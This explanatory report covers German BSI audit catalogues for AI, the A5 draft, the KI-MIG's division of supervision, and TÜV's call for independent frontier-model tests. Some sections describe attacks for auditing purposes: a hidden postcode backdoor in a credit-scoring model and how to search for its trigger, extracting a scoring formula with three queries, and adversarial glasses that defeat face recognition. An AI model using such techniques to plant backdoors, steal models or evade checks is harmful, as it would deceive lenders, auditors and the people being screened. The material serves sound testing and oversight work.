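| IT security | Access controls, networks, suppliers | Documents and technical tests |
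| Monitoring | Performance over time, anomalies, response to incidents | Logs |
| Performance | Correct results, efficiency, reliability, overfitting | Technical tests |
| Governance | Organisation, review of AI policies, staff skills, legal questions | Documents |
| Human oversight | Whether people can step in, and whether it works | Documents and trials with staff |
| Fairness | Bias, ethics, accessibility | Documents and technical tests |
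| Transparency | Explanations, information for users, documentation | Documents and technical tests |
| Data quality and management | Sources, integrity, consent, documentation | Documents and measurements |
| Development | Technical documentation, choice of model, controlled release | Documents |

The BSI suggests methods and tools for checking the documents in which a bank records its decisions and for running technical tests of what the system does. Stephan Neumann, who heads the security testers at usd, considers this combination exemplary.

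Human oversight shows why auditors need both document checks and practical tests. A bank may have a written rule that an employee reviews every rejected loan application and can overturn the decision. An auditor who reads the rule and finds the employee's initials on each file would have no objection. But the auditor could also add 20 applications with deliberately wrong scores to a week's work. If the employee corrects only six, the review is largely ineffective, even though the records are in order.

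### The opening questionnaire

An assessment begins with a questionnaire. According to iason, the questionnaire adapts the evaluation to the system's characteristics and risks, and a bank can use the catalogue for a self-assessment or an external audit. The invented questions and answers below illustrate how this adaptation works for a model that a bank has trained to score consumer loan applications.

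| Question | Bank's answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system affect decisions about individuals? | Yes | Include fairness, explanations and human oversight |
| Did the bank train it on personal data? | Yes | Include consent, origin and deletion of data |
| Can outsiders influence its inputs? | Yes, applicants fill in a form | Include tests for manipulated applications |
| Does it generate text or images for customers? | No | Leave out the labelling of AI-generated content |

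The selection saves work because a bank doesn't have to explain why tests of image labels don't apply to its scoring model. But one wrong answer can remove a whole group of tests. For example, a bank may answer that outsiders can only use a web form, forgetting that loan brokers can submit applications through an automated interface. The testers may then never try thousands of inputs in a row. An external auditor should therefore compare the answers with the system before accepting the shorter list.

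### Where the scoring model's data came from

ADVISORI's *Strategic AI governance in the financial sector* (2025) lists some of the criteria by number and subject. DQM-03 and DQM-04, among others, concern complete documentation of where data came from and how the bank processed and deleted it. The auditor mainly checks documents for this. They could pick training records at random and ask the bank to trace each one back to a real application, list the changes made to it, and show when it has to be deleted.

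These records matter for security too. ADVISORI's *AI in finance* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a credit-scoring model approve any application with an inconspicuous feature, such as a certain combination of postcodes. The bank notices the backdoor only when borrowers stop repaying their loans.

Searching for an unknown trigger is close to hopeless for an image classifier, but a scoring model has far fewer possible inputs. Germany has about 8,000 postcodes, so there are about 64 million pairs of home and workplace postcodes. A tester can take a rejected application, try every pair, and see which ones get it approved. At 100,000 applications a second, this takes about 11 minutes.

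The search succeeds only if the tester has guessed the kind of trigger correctly. If the trigger also includes one of 300 possible loan amounts, the same search takes about 53 hours, and each further field multiplies the time. A tester who checks records of origin doesn't need to guess the kind of trigger, and might find that every approval with an unusual pair of postcodes came from the same broker in the same week.

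### Copying the model

AISR-17 and AISR-18 concern protection against model theft and manipulated outputs, according to ADVISORI. One way to test for theft is to attempt it. Suppose the bank's website shows applicants their score, and the model is a simple sum:

score = 300 + 40 × monthly income in thousands of euros + 10 × years with the current employer.

The bank approves loans for scores of 450 points or more. An outsider who suspects that the model adds weighted values can work out all three numbers by submitting three made-up enquiries.

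| Income (thousands of euros) | Years with employer | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 380 |
| 3 | 0 | 420 |
| 2 | 1 | 390 |

The second score is 40 points above the first, which gives the weight for income. The third is 10 points above the first, which gives the weight for years of employment. Subtracting 2 × 40 from 380 leaves the constant, 300. Recovering a model of this kind with 20 weights would take 21 well-chosen enquiries.

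The copy makes fraud easier. An applicant who earns €3,000 and has spent two years with the same employer scores 440. With the formula, they know that claiming a third year is enough, so they don't need to invent a salary that might attract attention.

Real scoring models are often more complicated, for example a combination of many decision trees, and a thief can usually only approximate them. The tester then has to measure how closely the copy matches the original. Suppose the two reach the same decision on 930 of 1,000 new applications. If the bank approves 80% of applications, even a model that approves everyone would match the original on 800 of them, so the test report should give both figures.

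The bank can respond by showing only the decision instead of the score, limiting the number of enquiries, and checking employment against payslips. The tester should then repeat the attack. But withholding information from attackers also withholds it from honest customers, and TR-01 concerns the explainability of models that influence decisions. If the bank tells rejected applicants that one more year with their employer would have been enough, honest customers get a useful explanation, but fraudsters learn exactly what to write. Checking payslips avoids this conflict because the bank can explain its decisions without relying on applicants' honesty.

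### Fairness in lending

According to ADVISORI, fairness requires a bank to identify sensitive characteristics such as gender or origin, measure whether the results disadvantage some groups, and reduce any bias. This involves both documents and a technical test, and the outcome can depend on which metric the bank chooses.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants born in Germany would repay a loan, and 800 of 1,000 born abroad would. A perfect model would approve exactly those who would repay.

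| Measure | Born in Germany | Born abroad | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants approved | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Share of reliable applicants approved | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

If the bank sets a limit of five points, the model fails on the measure in the first row and passes on the one in the second. To equalise the approval rates, the bank would have to turn down 100 reliable applicants born in Germany, lend to 100 people born abroad who will not repay, or do some of each. Both measures are defensible, but the bank has to justify its choice before the test. Otherwise it can run both and report only the one it passed.

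The more favourable measure is also harder to use. A bank only finds out whether people repay if it lends to them. If it turns down 300 applicants, it never learns how many were reliable, so it can't calculate the share of reliable applicants it approved. It could make small loans to a random sample of applicants it would normally reject, but that costs money. Most banks would rather estimate, so an auditor should ask how they made the estimate.

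Since September 2025 banks have also been able to consult a free 35-page specification, DIN's *Fairness of AI-based applications in the financial sector* (2025).

### Who accepts what remains

ADVISORI reads AISR-19 as making residual risk management mandatory. Since use of the catalogue is voluntary, the requirement can only apply to organisations that want to meet its criteria.

A cloud provider in an AIC4 audit can accept a risk that falls mainly on its customers. A bank, by contrast, loses its own money if fraudsters get past its scoring model, so it has a good reason to take the test results seriously. But when the model wrongly rejects a reliable applicant, the bank loses only the interest, and the applicant bears most of the harm. Auditors therefore have more reason to question a bank's generous limit for unfair rejections than its limit for fraud.

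According to a summary on Mondaq, the financial supervisor BaFin has its own non-binding guidance on how institutions should include AI in their existing IT governance, testing and supplier oversight. In July 2026 BaFin began to monitor the sector's use of AI more closely under an EU regulation, according to dpa-AFX's *Bafin überwacht KI-Einsatz in Banken und Versicherungen* (2026). A bank can show BaFin its test results from the catalogue, but the BSI describes meeting the criteria only as a "possible contribution" to compliance with the AI Act.

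### Generative AI in the federal administration

The *Kriterienkatalog für generative KI in der Verwaltung* is for federal authorities that use generative AI, and is available only in German. usd describes it as a non-binding guide for now. It covers a system from development through operation to decommissioning, and includes guidelines for risk analysis, documentation and regular review.

Other federal guidance is more general. The digital ministry (BMDS) asks staff to use AI responsibly and ethically in its guidelines for the federal administration, but an auditor can't test this requirement.

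The lack of binding limits has become a political issue. A paper from August by the Bundestag (2026) records that members asked about AI in the administration. The government replied that authorities use AI within existing law, such as the AI Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and data protection law. The members objected that this answer contained no concrete catalogue of criteria, internal test standards or binding limits. The BSI's catalogue, by then available for about a year, could have supplied the criteria but not the binding limits, because it is voluntary.

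Authorities will often build an application around a model that a company trained and runs. For example, a pension authority might use such a language model to summarise letters objecting to its decisions. The authority controls its own software but not the model's training. The table applies the catalogue's subjects to this case.

| Subject | What the authority can show | What it needs from the model's provider |
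|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Which letters the model reads, and what happens if a summary leaves out an argument | Known weaknesses, and where the provider processes the letters |
| Documentation | The model's version, the instructions it receives, its access rights | The origin of the training data, and notice of changes |
| Regular review | Results on a fixed set of letters | Access to the old version for comparison |
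| Decommissioning | A plan for working without the model | Confirmation that the provider has deleted the letters |

Much of the right-hand column has to go into the contract, because the authority has little means of obtaining it after signing. The BSI's generative AI paper likewise recommends careful selection of the model and operator for almost every risk.

### Evidence for a regular review

The guidelines cover what usd calls "regular review of the AI systems used". In practice, an authority would need to record more than the fact that a review took place. Useful evidence would include the model's version, the test letters, the results, and the name of the person who decided whether the authority could go on using the model.

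Suppose the pension authority keeps 200 old letters for which experts have listed the points a summary must contain. The old version of the model summarises 188 of them correctly. The provider then installs a new version, which gets 171 right.

Comparing the letters one by one is more informative than comparing the totals. The new version fails on 20 letters that the old one handled correctly, and succeeds on three where the old one failed. The other 177 results are unchanged. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 23 changes would be as likely to be an improvement as a deterioration. The probability of at least 20 deteriorations would then be

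(1,771 + 253 + 23 + 1) / 2^23 = 1/4,096.

The numbers in brackets count the ways to have 20, 21, 22 or 23 deteriorations among 23 changes. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and the authority can tell the provider that the update made the system worse for this task.

The calculation does not show whether 171 correct summaries out of 200 are enough, because that depends on whether officials still read the original letters. A poor summary wastes some time if they do, but if they read only the summary, someone may lose a pension because the model left out their best argument.

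### When is a criterion met?

The two catalogues differ most in how precisely they describe testing. The finance catalogue lists evaluation requirements, methods and possible tools for each criterion, which gives a tester examining a scoring model a starting point. The administration catalogue offers guidelines, so authorities have to develop more of the test themselves.

Neither catalogue defines when a result is good enough. According to Nicole Trebel, a consultant at usd, they set no specific methods, thresholds or test processes and leave a great deal of responsibility to the organisation. Her criticism about methods seems too harsh on the finance catalogue, for which the BSI describes both test methods and a process. The likely explanation is that the BSI suggests methods without prescribing them, so a bank can use others.

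Trebel's criticism is more serious on thresholds. ADVISORI advises banks to prove fairness with measurements, "defined threshold values" and documented corrections, and attributes this to the BSI. The two consultancies agree if the bank has to define the values. In the lending example, the bank would then choose both the five-point limit and the measure it applies to.

Trebel also considers ISO/IEC and NIST standards more specific than the catalogues. For AI, this is true of some of them at most. For example, a bank could fully meet the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 without learning what difference in approval rates is acceptable.

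Her colleague Raphael Heinlein, an auditor, is more positive. He finds the criteria detailed enough for internal and external audits, and reported in August 2025 that such audits were already under way in the financial sector. The two judgements are compatible, because an auditor can use a detailed list to find missing tests, records and responsibilities and still have to ask the bank what counts as a pass.

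### Trials of the Fraunhofer catalogue

Researchers in Graz have published two trials of a catalogue comparable to the BSI's, the AI assessment catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues at Fraunhofer. It works like a detailed questionnaire and covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor collects evidence for each dimension and uses it to argue that the system is trustworthy.

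Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, tried it on EmoPy, a free program that recognises emotions in faces. EmoPy is part of RIOT, an art installation that films the viewer with a webcam and changes the plot of a film according to the viewer's expression. They chose EmoPy because its code was open, fairly small and well documented, which should have made it an easy case.

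The catalogue gave the assessment a clear structure, but Autischer and colleagues found it cumbersome and slow to use. Nobody was developing EmoPy any more. The original developers answered questions, but the assessors otherwise depended on old articles and code. The system failed several requirements, and since nobody could change it, the assessors could only record the failures.

An authority that rents a language model may face a similar problem. Its provider still has developers, but they may not answer questions about the training data, and the authority itself can't repair the model. It can also inspect much less than the assessors in Graz, who could read all the code.

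In the follow-up study, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the program so that they could correct it. They first made a version that behaved as much like EmoPy as possible, then assessed it, improved it and assessed it again. They covered only reliability and fairness, which their risk analysis had rated as medium. Other dimensions had the same rating, but they did not have time for those.

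The first assessment found that the data contained too little information about age and ethnic group to judge fairness. The team switched to datasets with this information. Technical tests then revealed further problems with the documentation, the test procedures and the consistency of the results. The improved version was more accurate and reliable, and met the criteria in both dimensions.

These findings support the BSI's decision to combine document checks with technical tests, because the tests exposed faults that Autischer and colleagues believe an assessor could miss by reading documents alone. They also suggest that a catalogue is most useful while developers can still change the system. If a bank first consults the finance catalogue after its scoring model has gone live, it may find that information it should have recorded earlier is missing, as happened in the assessment of EmoPy.

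The favourable final verdict is weaker evidence because the same team rebuilt, improved and judged the system, and knew the questions in advance. This is a sensible way to study the process, but it does not show that an outside auditor would have agreed.

The fairness result also depends on labels that the team created with an adapted version of FairFace, a tool that estimates a person's age, sex and ethnic group from a photograph. Wrong labels tend to hide differences. Suppose a model is right for 90% of one group and 70% of another equally large group, and the tool puts 10% of each group into the other. The measured accuracies are then

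0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%

and

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 90% = 72%.

Errors in the labels shrink the measured gap from 20 points to 16, so a model would pass a test with a limit of 18. A bank that has no record of applicants' origin and guesses it from their names would run the same risk.

Autischer and colleagues conclude that the Fraunhofer catalogue is good preparation but cannot replace the European standards that are still missing. A more demanding trial of the finance catalogue would have two teams independently assess the same scoring model. If the teams selected different criteria from the questionnaire, or set limits so far apart that one team passed the model and the other failed it, the BSI would know which entries need more precise wording.

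## The A5 draft and the BSI's tasks under the EU AI Act

The catalogues for finance and the federal administration cover banks and ministries, but not hospitals or toy manufacturers. In mid-2026 the BSI published a draft framework that would cover all of them, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5). A few weeks later Germany enacted the KI-MIG, which implements the AI Act and gives the BSI tasks in supervising AI. A5 is voluntary, but the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will be compulsory.

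### Who could use A5

AIC4 is designed for cloud service providers and the customers who read their audit reports. According to usd, A5 addresses everyone along the AI value chain, including the organisations that operate a system and the people who oversee it. The BSI wants to help them assess risks and meet regulatory requirements.

A hospital that rents software for sorting X-rays could therefore commission an audit of its own part of the work. The auditor might check who responds when the software fails, and whether radiologists still look at images it has marked as normal. The software company's AIC4 report could not cover either point.

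Separate audits can leave gaps, though. One auditor may examine the software company's model and another may examine the hospital's staff, while nobody examines the program that converts the hospital's images before the model processes them. An A5 report would have to state exactly which part of the system it covers.

The first criteria form a baseline module for any technology and any use. Since usd calls them the first, others should follow, presumably for particular technologies or applications. The baseline module's wide scope limits how precise its criteria can be. For example, a hypothetical criterion might require an organisation to test its system against the attacks named in its risk analysis. This would suit an image classifier, an e-mail assistant and a credit-scoring model, but the tester would alter pixels in the first case, send hostile messages in the second and try to copy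 the model in the third. No single pass mark fits all three, so if the BSI sets any technical limits, they will probably have to come in later modules.

The audit method follows C5 and the auditing standard ISAE 3000, so an audit would produce an auditor's report, not a certificate from the BSI.

### A5 beside AIC4

usd writes that A5 provides criteria and an audit method for trustworthy AI "for the first time". That is too generous, because AIC4 had offered both for cloud services five years earlier. The wider scope is new.

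| | AIC4 | A5 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations under audit | Providers of AI cloud services | Providers, operators and others along the value chain |
| Technology | Standard machine-learning methods | Any |
| Subject | Mainly the information security of the service | The trustworthiness of AI systems |
| Structure | 39 criteria in seven areas, used together with C5 | A baseline module, apparently with more to come |
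| Status | Unchanged since February 2021 | Draft in German, open for comments until 31 August 2026 |

"Trustworthiness" often includes fairness, so A5 may again bring the BSI up against the limits of its mandate.

It is unclear whether A5 will replace AIC4. usd does not describe A5 as a successor, and the BSI still promises a revision of AIC4 on its page for that catalogue. A cloud provider with an AIC4 report therefore has no reason to discard the report. But in the long run, the BSI would find it hard to justify two catalogues with the same audit method and overlapping questions for cloud providers.

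usd announced that it would take part in the consultation. It also lists A5 among the possible bases for its own AI audits. A customer who buys such an audit should ask which version the auditor used, because the BSI may change the criteria in response to comments. A report against the draft could be out of date as soon as the final version appears.

### The cybersecurity requirement in Article 15

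The AI Act sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, score borrowers or identify people by their faces. Article 15 requires such a system to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It must also withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses.

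The article requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, inputs that make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The BSI's short guide for developers covers largely the same dangers.

The duty in Article 15 has no numerical threshold. Suppose a company sells software that compares faces in a stadium crowd with a list of banned visitors. In a test with 200 photographs of people on the list, the software recognises 190, but only 170 when the same people wear glasses with a printed pattern designed to confuse it. At these rates, if 20 banned visitors come to a match, the software will miss an average of one without the glasses and three with them. Article 15 does not settle whether this performance is "appropriate".

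Article 13 at least requires the company to state in the instructions for use what level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity it tested and users can expect, along with known circumstances that may affect that level. AIC4 also asks providers to disclose the limits of their services' robustness, but only if they choose to have an audit. Under the AI Act, every buyer of a high-risk system should receive this information.

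### A later start for high-risk systems

The AI Act was to apply in general from 2 August 2026, according to the government's bill in the Bundestag. Politikexpress' *KI-Verordnung* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an EU package of amendments to digital laws, then postponed parts of it. In April, while negotiations on the proposal continued, the compliance company GLACIS (2026) gave the likely new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys. The consultancy ADVISORI also gives December 2027 for the high-risk duties.

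On that timetable, the stadium company has about a year left to prepare. A supervisor cannot yet use Article 15 to object to the company's result with the printed glasses, but a customer can already refuse to buy because of it.

### How the KI-MIG involves the BSI

The law firm Simmons & Simmons reports in *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) that the Bundestag adopted the law on 11 June 2026 and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, agreed on 10 July. The law took effect on 29 July, Schäfer notes in *Bundesnetzagentur*. Member states should have named their authorities by 2 August 2025, so Germany was almost a year late.

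The enacted text, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), makes the Bundesnetzagentur the market surveillance authority unless the law provides otherwise. A market surveillance authority checks systems that companies sell or use and can act against those that break the rules. BaFin has this role for AI in regulated financial business.

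The law gives the BSI a supporting role, but does so indirectly. Most of the relevant provisions refer to the authority that Germany must name under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the EU's law on the security of products with digital components. The BSI performs the tasks until Germany names that authority. The government's CRA bill provided for the BSI to become that authority. The Bundestag has since passed the law, which will also let the BSI have insecure products taken off the market, as Löw (2026) reports in *CRA-Gesetz*. The BSI can therefore expect to keep its AI tasks.

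| Task | What the BSI does | Who else decides |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected security faults in high-risk systems | Informs the responsible market surveillance authority | That authority considers whether to act, and tells the BSI the result |
| Specifications for testing cybersecurity | Writes them together with the Bundesnetzagentur | BaFin writes separate ones for its own supervision, with the agreement of both |
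| Testing bodies for biometric systems | Authorises them and notifies the European Commission | The Commission and other member states can object |
| European guidelines, standards and common specifications | Contributes to the work on cybersecurity | The Commission and the European standards organisations |

If the BSI discovers that printed glasses defeat the stadium software, the KI-MIG does not allow it to order the company to fix the flaw. It informs the Bundesnetzagentur, which decides whether to step in. If the federal police use the software, a special chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur supervises its use. The chamber consists of the agency's president and vice-presidents, and the law protects it from outside instructions. If a state police force uses the software, the authority responsible under that state's law supervises.

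Software is often a product under the CRA too, but this does not give the BSI a second way to act against the stadium company, because the CRA leaves supervision of high-risk AI systems to the authorities responsible under the AI Act. A high-risk system that meets the CRA's security requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act, provided the manufacturer's declaration shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. In its March statement, the BSI called for smooth coordination between supervision under the two laws. The BSI would still supervise ordinary digital products connected to the software, such as the stadium's networked cameras, so a single security fault may concern both the BSI and the authority responsible under the AI Act.

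Public bodies, such as a pension authority, face less pressure because the law rules out fines against them for breaking the AI Act. The market surveillance authority must inform the body that oversees the pension authority and normally let that body comment before taking action.

The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) added a duty for the government to evaluate whether this division of labour works. The evaluation is due within 18 months, by late January 2028. If the high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027, the authorities will have had about eight weeks of experience with them by then. A second evaluation, due within three years of the law's start, will be more informative.

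### Are the joint test specifications binding?

In March 2026 the BSI told the Bundestag that it and the Bundesnetzagentur would write "binding" specifications for technical tests. Section 10 of the enacted law calls them only joint specifications. The committee proposed no change to that section, so parliament did not weaken it, and "binding" seems to have been the BSI's own reading of the bill.

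The difference may matter little to the Bundesnetzagentur's inspectors, who are unlikely to ignore a test procedure that their own agency helped to write, but it matters more to companies. Section 10 does not make a system automatically compliant with Article 15 if it passes such a test, or automatically unlawful if it fails. The stadium company could still argue that the prescribed attack was unrealistic for its product, and an inspector could still object to a weakness that the specifications don't cover.

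Even so, the specifications are the best chance so far to add what the BSI's catalogues leave out. They could prescribe the type of attack, the number of images, the attacker's knowledge and even a minimum result for a group of similar systems. If they only required providers to "test appropriately", inspectors would face the same uncertainty as an AIC4 auditor.

The joint specifications do not apply to the supervision of banks, insurers and other financial companies that fall under DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in the financial sector. BaFin has to write its own specifications for the institutions it supervises. A bank that has tested its credit-scoring model with the BSI's finance catalogue should therefore compare its tests with BaFin's specifications once they exist.

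### The BSI and the testers of biometric systems

As notifying authority, the BSI decides which organisations may carry out official assessments of high-risk biometric systems. It does not test the systems itself.

A testing company that wants to examine the stadium software must first satisfy the Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle, Germany's accreditation body, which assesses such companies and continues to monitor them. If the company meets the AI Act's requirements, the BSI authorises it to carry out assessments and may attach conditions or a time limit. The BSI then notifies the Commission and the other member states, and the authorisation takes effect only if none of them objects.

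The AI Act can require an outside assessment of biometric systems. Under Article 43, a provider may assess its biometric system internally only if it has applied the recognised European standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, an authorised testing body must assess the system. Providers of most other systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as software for ranking job applicants, assess their systems themselves.

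In April 2026 the umbrella organisation of Germany's chambers of commerce, DIHK (2026), warned that the authorities might not designate assessment bodies in time, which could delay compulsory external tests. In a hypothetical case where 30 providers each need a three-month assessment and two testing bodies can each handle two at a time, the last provider would wait two years for its result. Even if both bodies had started in December 2026, 14 of the 30 would still have no result in December 2027.

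In its July press release *KI-MIG*, the TÜV association also called for the rapid development of capable market surveillance authorities. It welcomed the decision to concentrate supervision at the Bundesnetzagentur.

### From a voluntary criterion to a legal one

European standards could reduce the need for outside assessments, but important ones are unfinished. The public could comment on DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft standard for human oversight, until 7 October 2026. The deadline for comments on DIN's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) was 11 November. The standards committees still have to deal with the comments and agree on final texts. The presumption of compliance applies only once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

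The KI-MIG gives the BSI a part in this process for cybersecurity, which may be its most effective task. A criterion in A5 influences only those who volunteer for an audit, but in a harmonised standard it would influence providers throughout the EU, because following the standard is the easiest way to show compliance.

A BSI criterion could also acquire legal weight in other ways.

| How the criterion gains weight | Who decides | What changes for a company |
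|---|---|---|
| A recognised European standard includes it | Standards organisations and the Commission | Authorities presume compliance if the company follows the standard |
| The Commission puts it into common specifications | The Commission | The same presumption applies |
| The joint test specifications include it | The BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur | Inspectors are likely to test for it |
| Another law requires an audit against it | Parliament or a ministry | The company needs the audit to do certain business |
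| A contract requires it | Buyer and seller | The buyer may have a claim if the seller falls short |

A separate law already requires many companies that process German health data to have a C5 report. Legislators could also require A5 reports. They would then have to decide which version counts and how long a report remains valid, questions that can be left to the market while the catalogue is voluntary.

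A contract is the quickest option because the customer does not have to wait for a standard. The stadium operator could require the software to recognise at least 80% of banned visitors who wear printed glasses, but this requirement would protect only that operator.

### What a favourable A5 report would not prove

Suppose the stadium company sets itself the target of 80%. An auditor working with A5 checks its test, confirms the 170 correct results out of 200 and issues an unqualified report. Later an inspector from the Bundesnetzagentur tries a stronger attack, adjusting the pattern on the glasses after each failed attempt, and the software recognises only 90 of 200 people. The auditor made no mistake, because the report covered the company's own test and target. The inspector has to judge whether the system meets Article 15.

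A company that needs an official assessment by an authorised testing body cannot submit an accountant's A5 report instead. The testing body may use the evidence behind the report, such as the test images and the records of where the training data came from, which could save time, but it has to reach its own conclusion.

The report also would not establish that the stadium may lawfully scan its visitors' faces. That depends on data protection law, which can prohibit an operator from using a system even if it is secure against manipulation.

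An A5 audit could still be worth the money. It would show a supervisor that the company had looked for weaknesses before anyone required it to. It could also uncover missing records while there was still time to create them, as the trial of the Fraunhofer catalogue on an emotion-recognition program did. But the company should not advertise the report as proof that its product complies with the AI Act.

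### The TÜV case for independent tests of frontier models

A5 and the KI-MIG barely cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, until someone builds them into a product. The KI-MIG applies to AI systems, while the European Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. A German inspector can examine a recruitment tool that uses such a model but has no comparable power over the company that trained the model.

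In November 2026 the TÜV association and its partner TÜV AI.Lab called for further measures in their whitepaper *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten* ("Making frontier AI safe"): independent tests, the development of testing expertise and an internationally binding safety framework. An international framework makes sense because a developer outside Germany can supply the same model to companies worldwide, and a purely German test would cover only a fraction of its uses.

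Experience with AIC4 supports the demand for independence, because AIC4 allows providers to set themselves an easy test. Independent testers of a frontier model would need to be free to choose their own attacks and publish unfavourable results.

The association's members also have a commercial interest in the answer because they sell testing. On 27 November 2026 the trade magazine manage it reported in *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* that the TÜV companies would begin regular operation of a joint AI certification programme in 2027. Clients can choose its three parts, AI Core Check, AI Risk Coverage and AI Assurance, individually, so two systems with a TÜV certificate may have passed different examinations.

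The TÜV companies support their case with their own survey, in which 73% of respondents considered voluntary AI certification by independent bodies important. When asked who could test AI reliably, 55% trusted independent testing organisations and only 6% trusted manufacturers. The survey shows a demand for outside tests, but it does not measure the testers' ability.

The trial runs do not settle that question either. The programme examines AI systems in a specific use, and its three pilot partners were a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and a care project called CoPilot Pflege. Someone who can check whether a care assistant gives sound advice on nursing may not know how to test whether a frontier model can break into a computer network. The whitepaper calls for more testing expertise, which suggests that there is too little today.

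A commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, and accountants who would earn money from A5 audits have one too. But it is a good reason to decide whether to require independent tests of frontier models separately from who may do them. Legislators can require the tests and let public institutes and university laboratories compete with inspection companies for the work. All of them should first have to show that they can find faults that someone else has hidden in a model.
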